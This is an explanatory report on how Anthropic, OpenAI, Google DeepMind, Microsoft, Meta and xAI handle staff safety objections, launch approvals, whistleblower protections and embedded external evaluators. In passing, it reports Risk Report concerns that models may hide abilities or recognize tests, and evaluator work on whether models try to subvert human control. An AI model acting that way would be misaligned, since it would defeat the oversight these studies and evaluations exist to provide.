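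The trust also lacked a board majority for part of 2026. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the LessWrong user loops (2026) examined the company's charter in early October and counted seven seats. The trust could fill four of them but had left one empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. If its three directors had voted to delay a launch and the other three had voted against the delay, the chief executive would have broken the tie, unless he had a conflict of interest. The trustees could have prevented this by filling the seat.

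Since the share sale, the seven founders have controlled 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters through a single special share. The share lapses if, for 90 days, fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds it. Their majority protects a cautious chief executive well against investors who want a faster release, but it protects an incautious one equally well.

The older critique *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust on terms Anthropic had not published. The October filing made the structure clearer but did not remove the worry. In Mowshowitz's reading, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Non-founder employees have their own class of shares, which votes only on limited matters. If he is right, Anthropic's staff could collectively protect the trust by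 refusing to join the founders. The 2023 revolt at OpenAI suggests that they might instead side with their chief executive.

### The rule that Anthropic dropped

The first version of the policy, in September 2023, contained a much stronger rule. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own required safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic committed to pausing development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described this as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks acceptable.

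Version 3.0 replaced that commitment on 24 February 2026. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Only the industry-wide measures are meant to keep the risk of catastrophe reliably low, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases, both involving models that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research. It will delay if it is clearly ahead of everyone and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make that argument, it will also delay until its own protections match theirs.

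Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. If one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would no longer be able to do safety research on the strongest models. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. It had also found lists of required controls too rigid for future models. Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. Kaplan told TIME that month that one-sided commitments no longer made sense while competitors were racing ahead.

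Whether this argument works depends on how much Anthropic's presence at the frontier reduces the risk from other companies, which nobody can measure. Suppose other companies' models create a 10% chance of catastrophe over some period, and releasing Anthropic's next model with unfinished safeguards would add one percentage point (both figures are invented). If staying at the frontier lets Anthropic's research and example cut the others' risk by a tenth, the total stays at 10%, the same as without the release. If the cut is a fifth, the total falls to 9%, and if it is only a twentieth, the total rises to 10.5%. A company that wants to release a model has an incentive to overestimate its good influence.

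Chris Painter of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, told TIME he worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could rise gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm. Employees also lost a rule they could cite. Under the old policy, an engineer who thought the safeguards were unfinished could say that a launch would break a published commitment, and management had to show that the safeguards were ready. Now a manager can agree that the safeguards fall short of the industry-wide standard and reply that Anthropic never promised to meet it alone. The engineer then also has to win an argument about competitors, probably with less information than the manager. Columbia's engineers likewise had no requirement to cite when they asked for photographs.

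Anthropic's defenders can argue that the old rule was weaker than it looked, because the company could rewrite it. In October 2024 Anthropic reported several minor breaches from the policy's first year, including a set of evaluations finished three days late. It then lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, arguing that the shorter interval led to rushed tests. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it launched the first model under its third safety level, Anthropic narrowed that level's security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. The company argued that, for biological weapons, the main danger was many people getting past a model's refusals, rather than someone stealing the model.

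Both changes may have been sensible, but a rule still constrains the company somewhat if the company must amend it before breaking it. Each amendment was public, so outsiders could see what had changed and ask why. Since February 2026, much of what would once have required an amendment has required only a judgment in a Risk Report.

The new version also includes provisions that objectors can use. Anthropic must say publicly whether it believes the benefits of its models justify their risks, and it must admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. In April, the trust gained the right to ask for an outside review of any Risk Report. Anthropic also clarified that month that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, but any company has that freedom.

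### Reporting a breach

An employee who thinks Anthropic has broken the policy can report it anonymously or by name. The officer receives these reports, but staff must also be able to go to others, including at least one executive who doesn't work under the officer. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, correct any breach it confirms and document its findings. The board receives a quarterly update on all reports, confirmed or not. If Anthropic confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly, and it may tell the public.

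In March 2026 Anthropic (2026) published an update to its separate policy on reporting and retaliation, which it had issued to staff a month earlier. The update added reporting channels and let employees ask informally whether something might be a breach. This is probably useful, because an employee who is unsure how to read a rule may be reluctant to formally accuse colleagues, and asking a question is much easier.

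Anthropic promises protection from retaliation to people who make reports. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements (contracts that forbid criticism of the company) in a way that could discourage current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly.

The arrangement is weakest when the complaint is about the officer, who approves launches, interprets the policy and handles reports of violations. The Responsible Scaling Policy then requires at least one person receiving the report to be a board member, but that director need not be one the trust chose. Amodei is a director, as is his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president and board chair. A complaint that the officer wrongly approved a launch will often also be about the chief executive, because both had to approve the Risk Report behind it. Requiring a director elected by the trust to receive these reports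 would easily fix this.

As at OpenAI, reporting a breach doesn't delay a launch while the company investigates, and the process covers only breaches, not bad judgment. The second limit matters more than it used to, because the policy now has fewer firm rules to break. Staff who think a Risk Report is wrong can comment on the draft, and their comments go to the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the trust. Similarly, at Naval Reactors, a dissent stays attached to the proposal. But Anthropic's policy doesn't require anyone to answer the comments.

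Until July, Anthropic promised unredacted reports to all staff with regular security clearance. It now promises them to at least 200 employees, and the rest get a lightly redacted version. Anthropic says some information is too sensitive to share so widely in a fast-growing company. That is plausible, since attackers would want to know its models' weaknesses. Two hundred readers is still a large audience, more than ever checked the reasoning of NASA's Mission Management Team.

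### The models Anthropic held back

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic did not release Claude to the public until March 2023. Amodei has since explained that he feared setting off a race between companies. The decision was expensive, but it does not meet the test for a changed outcome because there is no record of an employee objecting to a planned release. The company was small and had no scaling policy yet, and its founders made the decision.

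A written rule did affect the launch of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Since October 2024 the policy had required Anthropic to show that a model was far enough below each danger threshold, and when it tested Opus 4, it couldn't show this for biological and chemical weapons. In one trial, people who used the model to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high as people who had only the internet. Anthropic had not established that the model crossed the threshold, but it released the model on 22 May with the third level's protections. These included classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen conversations for dangerous requests.

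The burden of proof was supposed to work this way at Thiokol and Davis-Besse. The people who wanted the lighter safeguards had to show that the model was safe enough to launch with them, and when they couldn't, the heavier ones applied. The rule changed the conditions of the launch, although Anthropic announced no delay. The case doesn't show what would have happened if someone had objected and management had disagreed, because no objection is on record.

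By early 2026 the same requirement was becoming hard to meet for AI that speeds up AI research. On 10 February Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but acknowledged that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgment than it would like. Two weeks later it published version 3.0. Anthropic doesn't give this difficulty as its main reason for the rewrite, and crossing the threshold would have required a detailed safety argument rather than an automatic pause. Still, the timing suggests the old rule was about to become more burdensome to keep.

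In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It gave access only to selected organizations, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. Amodei later said that the company had held Mythos back for four months for safety, according to Constantin (2026), in *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top*. (This was separate from the US government's order in June, which forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models for about three weeks.)

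Anthropic's leaders made a sacrifice by restricting Mythos, but they did so out of caution, not because the policy required it. The policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research, but none for hacking. An employee who wanted Mythos held back because of its hacking skills would have had no rule to cite and no breach to report. If Amodei had wanted a general release in April, the officer's refusal would have been the only formal obstacle.

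Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers a later model, Mythos 5, and another that it calls "Model 2". It claims, among other things, that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. It also lists ways the argument could fail, such as models recognizing tests more often than Anthropic believes. One section is Claude's review of the risk assessment. Another describes the review models go through before internal deployment, which addresses the risk that they will do harm before any public release.

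The policy doesn't require Anthropic to publish what its human critics wrote or to include staff complaints in its Risk Reports. A report must disclose noteworthy departures from the safeguards that earlier reports described, so outsiders might learn that a safeguard had lapsed without learning whether anyone had warned about it. Anthropic could come closer to NASA's openness about the objections to STS-121 by including in each report a short summary of the strongest internal disagreement, with names removed.

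On 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, citing safety, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei wrote that the classifiers meant to catch misuse were not yet good enough for more capable models. Anthropic had also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. CyberScoop reported a six-week delay and quoted Amodei as saying it could last longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

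This case comes closest to passing the test. Anthropic delayed some planned launches, and its chief executive gave inadequate safeguards as the reason. The case lacks an objection, though. Someone at Anthropic must have measured the classifiers and reported that they fell short, but Amodei's explanation doesn't mention any disagreement. Six days earlier, the press had reported that many employees doubted the strongest internal models could be released safely, but that is a general doubt, not a recorded objection to a particular launch. As with GPT-6.1 Astra at OpenAI, the most likely explanation is that the safety staff and the executives saw the same bad result and agreed.

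Cautious leaders can protect the public as effectively as a successful objection can, and Anthropic has shown more caution in public than most of its rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. The delays in 2022 and 2026 support this claim. But Mowshowitz reads the company's share filing as making the automation of AI research the core of the business plan and warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. If Amodei concludes in January that the classifiers are good enough and the people who test them disagree, the officer can refuse to approve the launch, but the policy doesn't settle what happens next.

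## Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI: release review and its record

Anthropic's policy at least specifies which two officeholders must agree to a launch. Of the other big American developers, only Meta is similarly specific. Google DeepMind leaves the decision to a forum whose members it does not name, and Microsoft leaves it to unnamed executive officers. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a framework in August 2025 that does not identify who approves a release. SpaceX absorbed xAI in February 2026.

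| | Google DeepMind | Microsoft | Meta | xAI (August 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews a model | Launch Review forum | Staff who assess its capabilities, plus a Sensitive Uses team for high-impact products | Research and product teams, with other reviewers "as needed" | "Risk owners", whom xAI planned to designate |
| Who sits on the body, and who appoints them | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
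| Who makes the final decision | The forum | Executive officers or their delegates | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk | Undisclosed |
| Staff route around managers | "Escalation procedures", without details | Internal reporting, anonymous if the employee wishes | The same, though Meta was still writing the rules in April 2026 | Protection for warnings to government agencies |

### The written rules

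DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases, according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026). A separate AGI Futures Council, made up of senior managers and directors of Google's parent company, Alphabet, only gives advice, mostly on the long-term effects of AI as capable as people. Google doesn't say whether Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, can overrule the forum.

Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), once a model reaches one of the capability levels Google tracks, such as giving real help to people planning a biological attack, Google may release it only after "the appropriate governance function" accepts the residual risk. The February 2025 version gave examples of such bodies, including DeepMind's AGI Safety Council. The April 2026 version gives none, so an employee with doubts can't tell from it whom to convince. Google's reviewers may also argue that a model's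 marginal risk is low because a rival's public model is as capable and less well protected. Unlike Anthropic's policy, the framework does not send cases that rely heavily on this argument to the board.

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) commits the company to pausing both development and deployment if it finds a risk it can't reduce enough. This is a stronger promise than the one in OpenAI's newer document of the same title. Anthropic dropped a similar commitment in the same month that Microsoft renewed its own. However, Microsoft has set risk levels for only three of the five dangers it tracks. It is still working out how much risk to accept for loss of control and large-scale manipulation, so an employee worried about either has no threshold to cite. Many Microsoft products run on other companies' models, which the framework covers only if Microsoft retrains them with more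 than a third of the original computing power.

In October 2023 Microsoft told the British government that it and OpenAI had agreed on capability thresholds that would trigger a review before a model's first release, according to a statement quoted in Futurum Group's *Microsoft’s AI Safety Policies*. The reviewer was the companies' joint Deployment Safety Board, whose approval Microsoft had skipped for its GPT-4 test in India less than a year earlier. AGORA's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)* lists the board among the main features of Microsoft's approach, but the 2026 framework does not mention the board.

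Microsoft's Sensitive Uses team handles products that could affect someone's legal status or life chances, cause serious injury or restrict human rights. In the year to June 2026, the team took on more than 450 cases and the company reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI features and products, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026). That is about two sensitive cases and ten other reviews every working day. Microsoft does not give the number of refusals. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, co-lead the Responsible AI Council, which holds quarterly oversight meetings and so is unlikely to examine each case.

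In December 2023, Shane Jones, an engineer at Microsoft, reported internally that the company's image generator, Copilot Designer, could produce violent and sexualized pictures. Microsoft acknowledged his concerns but kept the product available. In March 2024 he wrote to the board and the Federal Trade Commission, CNBC published his account, and Microsoft blocked some of the prompts he had complained about.

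Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* gives the Chief AI Officer most of the power over launches. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk together rate a model's danger before safeguards are applied. Either may then approve the model, ask for more tests or require stronger protections. But another passage requires the Chief AI Officer's approval for a release, and the director works under that officer. Meta created the post of Chief AI Officer in 2025 and gave it to Alexandr Wang, who also led the laboratory that builds its models. Reports that someone has broken the framework go to an internal governance office, the Chief AI Officer and the director, so a complaint about a bad approval also goes to the person who gave it.

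Meta published these rules on 8 April 2026 with a safety report on a new model, Muse Spark (Meta, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*, 2026). The rules cover chemical and biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. Meta's ordinary risk review handles other dangers, including those in its best-documented internal dispute, over chatbots and children.

xAI's 2025 framework relies more on numbers than on people. The company aimed for Grok to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests about weapons, and to lie in fewer than half the cases in MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. The second target gives an objector almost nothing to work with, since a model that lied 49% of the time would meet it.

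### Two Google launches called experiments

In early 2023, Google was hurrying to release its own chatbot, Bard, in response to ChatGPT. In April, Bloomberg reported that one employee had written "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch" in a message nearly 7,000 colleagues saw. Another had found that Bard's scuba-diving advice would probably lead to serious injury or death.

The New York Times reported that two reviewers in Google's Responsible Innovation group recommended blocking Bard's release because they thought it made false and dangerous statements. Their director, Jen Gennai, removed the recommendation from the risk evaluation and, by the newspaper's account, played down the dangers. Gennai said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks the reviewers had missed. She also said the reviewers were not supposed to advise on whether to proceed, because Bard was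 an experiment. Senior leaders then approved a limited launch, and on 21 March Bard opened to people on a waiting list in the United States and Britain.

The reviewers could only advise, so Google's leaders were free to reject their recommendation. But the leaders may never have read it, whereas Thiokol's engineers at least got their charts to NASA. The objection may have affected how Google launched Bard, since the company told the Times it had kept Bard limited because of these debates. Seven weeks after the launch, Google dropped the waiting list and opened Bard to more than 180 countries.

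Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 as an experimental model, without a system card, and within days anyone could use it for free. Tulsee Doshi, who led product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google had not published a card because the release was experimental, and that it had already tested the model for safety. Google published a six-page card 22 days after the release and a fuller one after 34 days. That August, 60 British lawmakers signed a letter accusing Google of breaking the promises on openness it had made at a 2024 international summit in Seoul. Google said it was keeping its commitments.

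Nothing public suggests that staff objected to this release or that the tests found a reason to stop it. The harm was that outside experts could not scrutinize Google's test results for three weeks. The current framework partly addresses this problem. Google must now assess a new frontier model before its first external deployment, whatever it calls the release, except in low-risk cases such as access for a few trusted testers. The rule doesn't require Google to publish the results before launch.

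### Meta's chatbot rules

In April 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's chatbots would engage in sexual role-play with accounts registered to minors, and that staff in several departments had raised concerns. In August Reuters obtained Meta's internal standards for chatbots, which allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the standards. Meta confirmed the document was genuine, said the passages were mistakes that contradicted its policies, and deleted them after Reuters asked about them.

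The reviewers had signed off on the standards. A required sign-off is useless if the reviewers see nothing wrong or miss a few lines in a very long document.

Other staff saw the problem. In January 2026, Reuters reported on internal messages made public in a lawsuit by the state of New Mexico. Two years earlier, Ravi Sinha, the head of child safety policy, had written that letting adults create underage romantic characters was neither advisable nor defensible, and Meta's global head of safety had agreed. Notes of later discussions suggest that Mark Zuckerberg wanted to block explicit conversations with younger teenagers, but rejected parental controls and wanted fewer restrictions than staff had proposed. Meta accused the state of cherry-picking.

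The state chose which messages to quote, so Zuckerberg's reasons may be missing. This is still the best evidence of an override at any of the four companies, because senior employees objected in writing, on known dates, about a specific product. Meta tightened its rules after the press reports and suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters in January 2026.

NPR reported in May 2025 that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Product teams would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant answer, though Meta said that people would still review new and complex issues. Under this system, staff may be able to object only if someone first notices a problem.

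### Grok

xAI's troubles began with changes to a chatbot that the public was already using. On 14 May 2025 Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions on X, Musk's social network. xAI said that somebody had altered Grok's instructions without authorization and evaded its code review, and it promised checks to prevent this. In July another change led Grok to praise Hitler, and xAI took 16 hours to remove the faulty code. It launched Grok 4 the day after those posts without a system card, and published one six weeks later. There is no public record of a staff objection before either change.

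Around the start of 2026, people used Grok to undress women and children in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, some 23,000 of which appeared to show children. CNN reported that Musk had been unhappy with restrictions on Grok's image tool and that three members of xAI's small safety team had recently left. In February The Washington Post reported that safety staff at X had repeatedly warned managers beforehand that the tools could produce sexual images of children and celebrities.

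Both newsrooms relied on anonymous sources, and nobody has published the warnings. If the accounts are accurate, managers heard the objection and launched anyway. X announced in mid-January that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. By then, Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and British and Californian authorities had opened investigations. The blocks and investigations explain the change much better than the staff's warnings do.

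Former employees told The Verge that safety was "a dead org" at xAI. Musk replied that safety was everyone's job there, not a separate department's. Naval Reactors takes much the same view but also requires sign-offs, and xAI has not described any such procedure.

### Launches that review stopped or changed

By 2020, well before Bard, Google engineers Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer had built a capable chatbot and were pressing the company to let outsiders use it. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that executives had refused repeatedly, at least once because the chatbot did not meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. The engineers wanted to launch and the executives enforced the safety standard, so this is not a case of staff overruling management. But Google kept refusing until ChatGPT led it to reconsider.

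However, it held only at Google. De Freitas and Shazeer left in 2021 to found Character.AI, which opened its chatbots to the public the next year. In October 2024 a Florida mother sued Character.AI and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of those chatbots. Google's version might or might not have been safer, but the company's caution did not keep this kind of product from the public for long.

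When Meta released its Llama 2 models in July 2023, it held back the version with 34 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), saying it had not had enough time to red-team it. Meta's own tests also showed that this version gave unsafe answers more often than the others. Meta delayed a planned release, citing incomplete safety testing, but no one is named as having objected. A month later, it released a programming model of the same size based on Llama 2.

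Microsoft's reviewers have mostly changed the terms of a launch. Reuters reported in 2021 that they had approved a service that imitates voices, but required that the person imitated consent and that trained staff approve each customer. By Microsoft's own account, a review before the 2025 launch of its image generator MAI-Image-1 found that the model could put children in pictures when nobody had asked for them, for example when the request was for people jumping on a trampoline. The team made a small change, tightening the filter and accepting that it would block some harmless pictures.

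At the end of September 2026, Google released its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, only to vetted cybersecurity experts. Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* reported that Google wanted to keep the model from hackers and would gather testers' feedback before a wider release. No internal objection is on record, and Anthropic had already restricted Mythos in the same way, so Google may have been following its rival's example. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is dated October 2026, so outsiders could read about the tests while access was still restricted, whereas the public had access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before it could read about that model's tests.

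### What outside ratings measure

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has experts grade developers using published documents and a company survey. In July 2025 they gave Google DeepMind a C− and Meta and xAI a D each, and did not grade Microsoft. The same month SaferAI, a French nonprofit that scores risk management, ranked Meta above Google, giving Meta 22%, Google 20% and xAI 18%. The institute's grades also cover current harms and how much companies disclose, while SaferAI looks mainly at how a company says it will identify and control risks.

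A later SaferAI study scored twelve companies' frameworks, including Microsoft's, between 8% and 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would still have scored only 52%, which is evidence that the written rules are weak across companies. The 2026 assessment *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* judges Google's update an improvement overall but calls the new governance section thin and finds little external accountability.

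None of these methods would have detected what happened to the Bard evaluation. A rater in 2023 could have credited Google with a review group and a written assessment, and only leaks revealed that the recommendation had disappeared. Raters who reward numerical thresholds might give xAI credit for its target on lying. Developers could make comparisons more informative by reporting how many launches they reviewed, how many drew a written objection and how many they then delayed or changed. Microsoft already publishes how many launches it reviewed.

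## Legal protection, outside review and collective action by AI staff

Management at every major AI developer can get around an employee's objection, so staff who want their objections to stand have to seek help from the law, independent evaluators, the government or each other.

### What retaliation law gives nuclear and airline workers

Congress has protected nuclear workers who report safety problems since 1978, and airline workers since 2000. A nuclear worker who suffers retaliation has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department, and an airline worker has 90. The worker only has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. A worker who wins can get the job back, with lost pay and damages.

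These legal protections do not themselves stop a reactor or an airplane. The nuclear law treats retaliation separately from safety hazards, so the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) may not postpone action on a serious hazard because a retaliation case about it is pending. The law also protects workers who refuse to do something illegal after telling the employer why, but the employer can ask someone else to do it. Galatis's complaint about Millstone had force because the NRC could keep the reactors shut.

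Cases can also take years. John Barnett, a quality manager at Boeing, filed a complaint in January 2017 and was still giving evidence in it when he died in March 2024. Awards are also small compared with the cost of a delay. In an invented example, if a delay would cost a company $50 million and firing the engineer who demands it carries a 50% chance of a $2 million award, the expected cost of the firing is only $1 million. Retaliation law probably does more to encourage workers to raise concerns than to make companies act on them.

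### The right to warn

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticize the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later described the GPT-4 test in India, refused, although he estimated that the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. After the news site Vox reported the terms, Altman apologized and OpenAI released former staff from them.

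On 4 June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law was inadequate because it focuses on illegal acts, and many of the dangers they feared did not involve breaking the law. They asked companies to drop non-disparagement terms that covered criticism about risks, to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts, and to support open criticism. They also asked for protection for people who went public after other routes had failed.

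OpenAI had abandoned its terms before the letter appeared, so the letter did not cause that change. In July, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements discouraged staff from talking to regulators. Senator Warren and Representative Trahan then wrote to Altman for details of the company's whistleblower protections, to judge "whether federal intervention may be necessary". OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns that October.

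### The new rules in California and Europe

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and protects some whistleblowers. The European Union extended its general whistleblower rules to breaches of its AI Act on 2 August 2026.

| Rules | Who has protection | What they can report | Whom they can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear law | Employees of plants and contractors | Violations and safety hazards | The employer, regulators or Congress |
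| US airline law | Employees of airlines, their contractors and, since 2020, manufacturers | Violations of aviation safety rules | The employer or the federal government |
| SB 53 | AI staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law | The state's attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate |
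| EU rules | Employees, contractors, applicants and former staff | Breaches of the AI Act | The employer or the authorities, and the public as a last resort |

SB 53 protects a narrow group that probably excludes an engineer who trains models and happens to notice a danger, although California's general law protects any employee who reports illegal conduct. Large developers must also run a channel for anonymous reports, give the person who made a report monthly updates, and inform officers and directors every quarter, except any who are accused in the report. SB 53 partly meets two of the 2024 letter's requests, an anonymous channel and limits on gagging agreements, but it doesn't protect anyone who goes to the press.

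The EU's AI Office, which oversees the most capable models, opened an online tool for anonymous reports in November 2025, and its staff can reply without learning who sent them. Since August 2026 the European Commission, which includes the office, has been able to restrict a model's sale in the EU, so a report could in principle reach someone who can stop a launch there. But most people who build the big American models work in the United States, where EU law would probably do little to protect an engineer fired for reporting.

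It is too early to tell whether these routes work. California's attorney general must publish yearly summaries of employees' reports starting in 2027, and no report through either system is publicly known to have changed a release.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced in May 2025, would reach further. It would protect employees and contractors who report a substantial danger from AI even if nobody had broken a law, and it would void contracts that waive this protection. The bill went to a Senate committee and does not appear to have become law.

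### Three firings at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), they accused the company of using pretexts to punish them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI said it fired them for mishandling sensitive information. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, connects the three researchers with the investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

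SB 53 would probably protect people in such jobs if they had warned their managers about a catastrophic danger. It would not protect them for giving company information to outside researchers, so the case would depend on what they shared and with whom. It is unclear whether any of the three has brought a claim.

OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2024, when it fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over alleged leaks. In *OpenAI #8*, Mowshowitz reports Aschenbrenner's claim that his conversations with outsiders were normal at the company, which several dozen former colleagues confirmed. Developers have good reason to guard their secrets, since a leak could help someone steal a model or get past its safeguards. But safety researchers often need outsiders to check their work, and if the line between consultation and leaking is vague, cautious researchers won't consult anyone.

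The fired researchers said their dismissal would make colleagues afraid to raise concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026), Koch, who helps AI whistleblowers, took the firings as evidence against self-regulation. If OpenAI's account is right, colleagues' fear may be misplaced, but those who can't see the evidence may feel it anyway.

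### Assessors inside OpenAI

Outside evaluators have mostly tested finished models through external interfaces. On 12 September 2026 Altman promised them "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems, following a similar pledge by Anthropic. Nuclear plants have had a comparable arrangement for decades, with federal rules giving the NRC's resident inspectors the same unfettered access as regular employees.

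OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert human control. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

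Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, in which Transluce staff examine OpenAI's alignment tests and a handful of models, at least one of them internal. They take no payment. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce may publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce says the access is not "employee-like".

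A dispute over access or redactions goes first to a contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the board's Safety and Security Committee, which Transluce can also approach directly. The committee will receive the unredacted findings. Because it can halt a release, the assessors can reach a body with the power to overrule Altman, which ordinary employees cannot do under the Preparedness Framework. But the dispute procedure covers only the conditions of the assessment, so neither Transluce nor the other assessors can hold up a launch themselves.

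Employees cannot easily use this route. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff talk to each other, and said that staff "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

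*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Requiring a check is sensible, because one employee's impression may be wrong. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can publish the refusal. Apollo can also explain how redactions affect its conclusions, and OpenAI may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavorable.

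Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, so only the committee will see those findings. The public will therefore learn least about unreleased models, which caused the most serious incidents of the summer. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the principles OpenAI issued in September also gave the company time to fix problems before publication. Security researchers commonly allow software companies the same delay, but it could postpone a warning until after the launch it concerns.

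*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research institute GovAI, recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter and clear ways to escalate concerns. A six-week visit falls well short of that. Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's program because it is voluntary, but he thinks it doesn't meet Altman's promise. The assessors have barely started, so they have not yet changed a launch.

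### A government power to block

Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators too, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require them. In November he proposed federal legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and control over the pace of the frontier. In *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*, Deutscher (2026) reports that developers would have to assess a model's risks before starting to build it and before using it internally. A federal agency or a licensed auditor would check their work. The government would block models that crossed capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

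This last power resembles the commitment to pause that Anthropic dropped in February 2026 because it feared its rivals would not follow. A law would remove that objection by binding the rivals too. An engineer who thought the safeguards were unfinished would again have a rule to cite, and could cite it to evaluators outside management. None of the five elements protects dissenting staff directly. But *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) explains that Amodei also wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, which would presumably leave SB 53's protections in place.

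Anthropic has also adopted a trial rule that could help objectors now. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model in research on improving later ones. Thiokol's engineers had one evening to make their case, and each hour they took threatened the launch date. Under Anthropic's rule, an objection causes no further delay unless it is still unresolved when the 14 days end.

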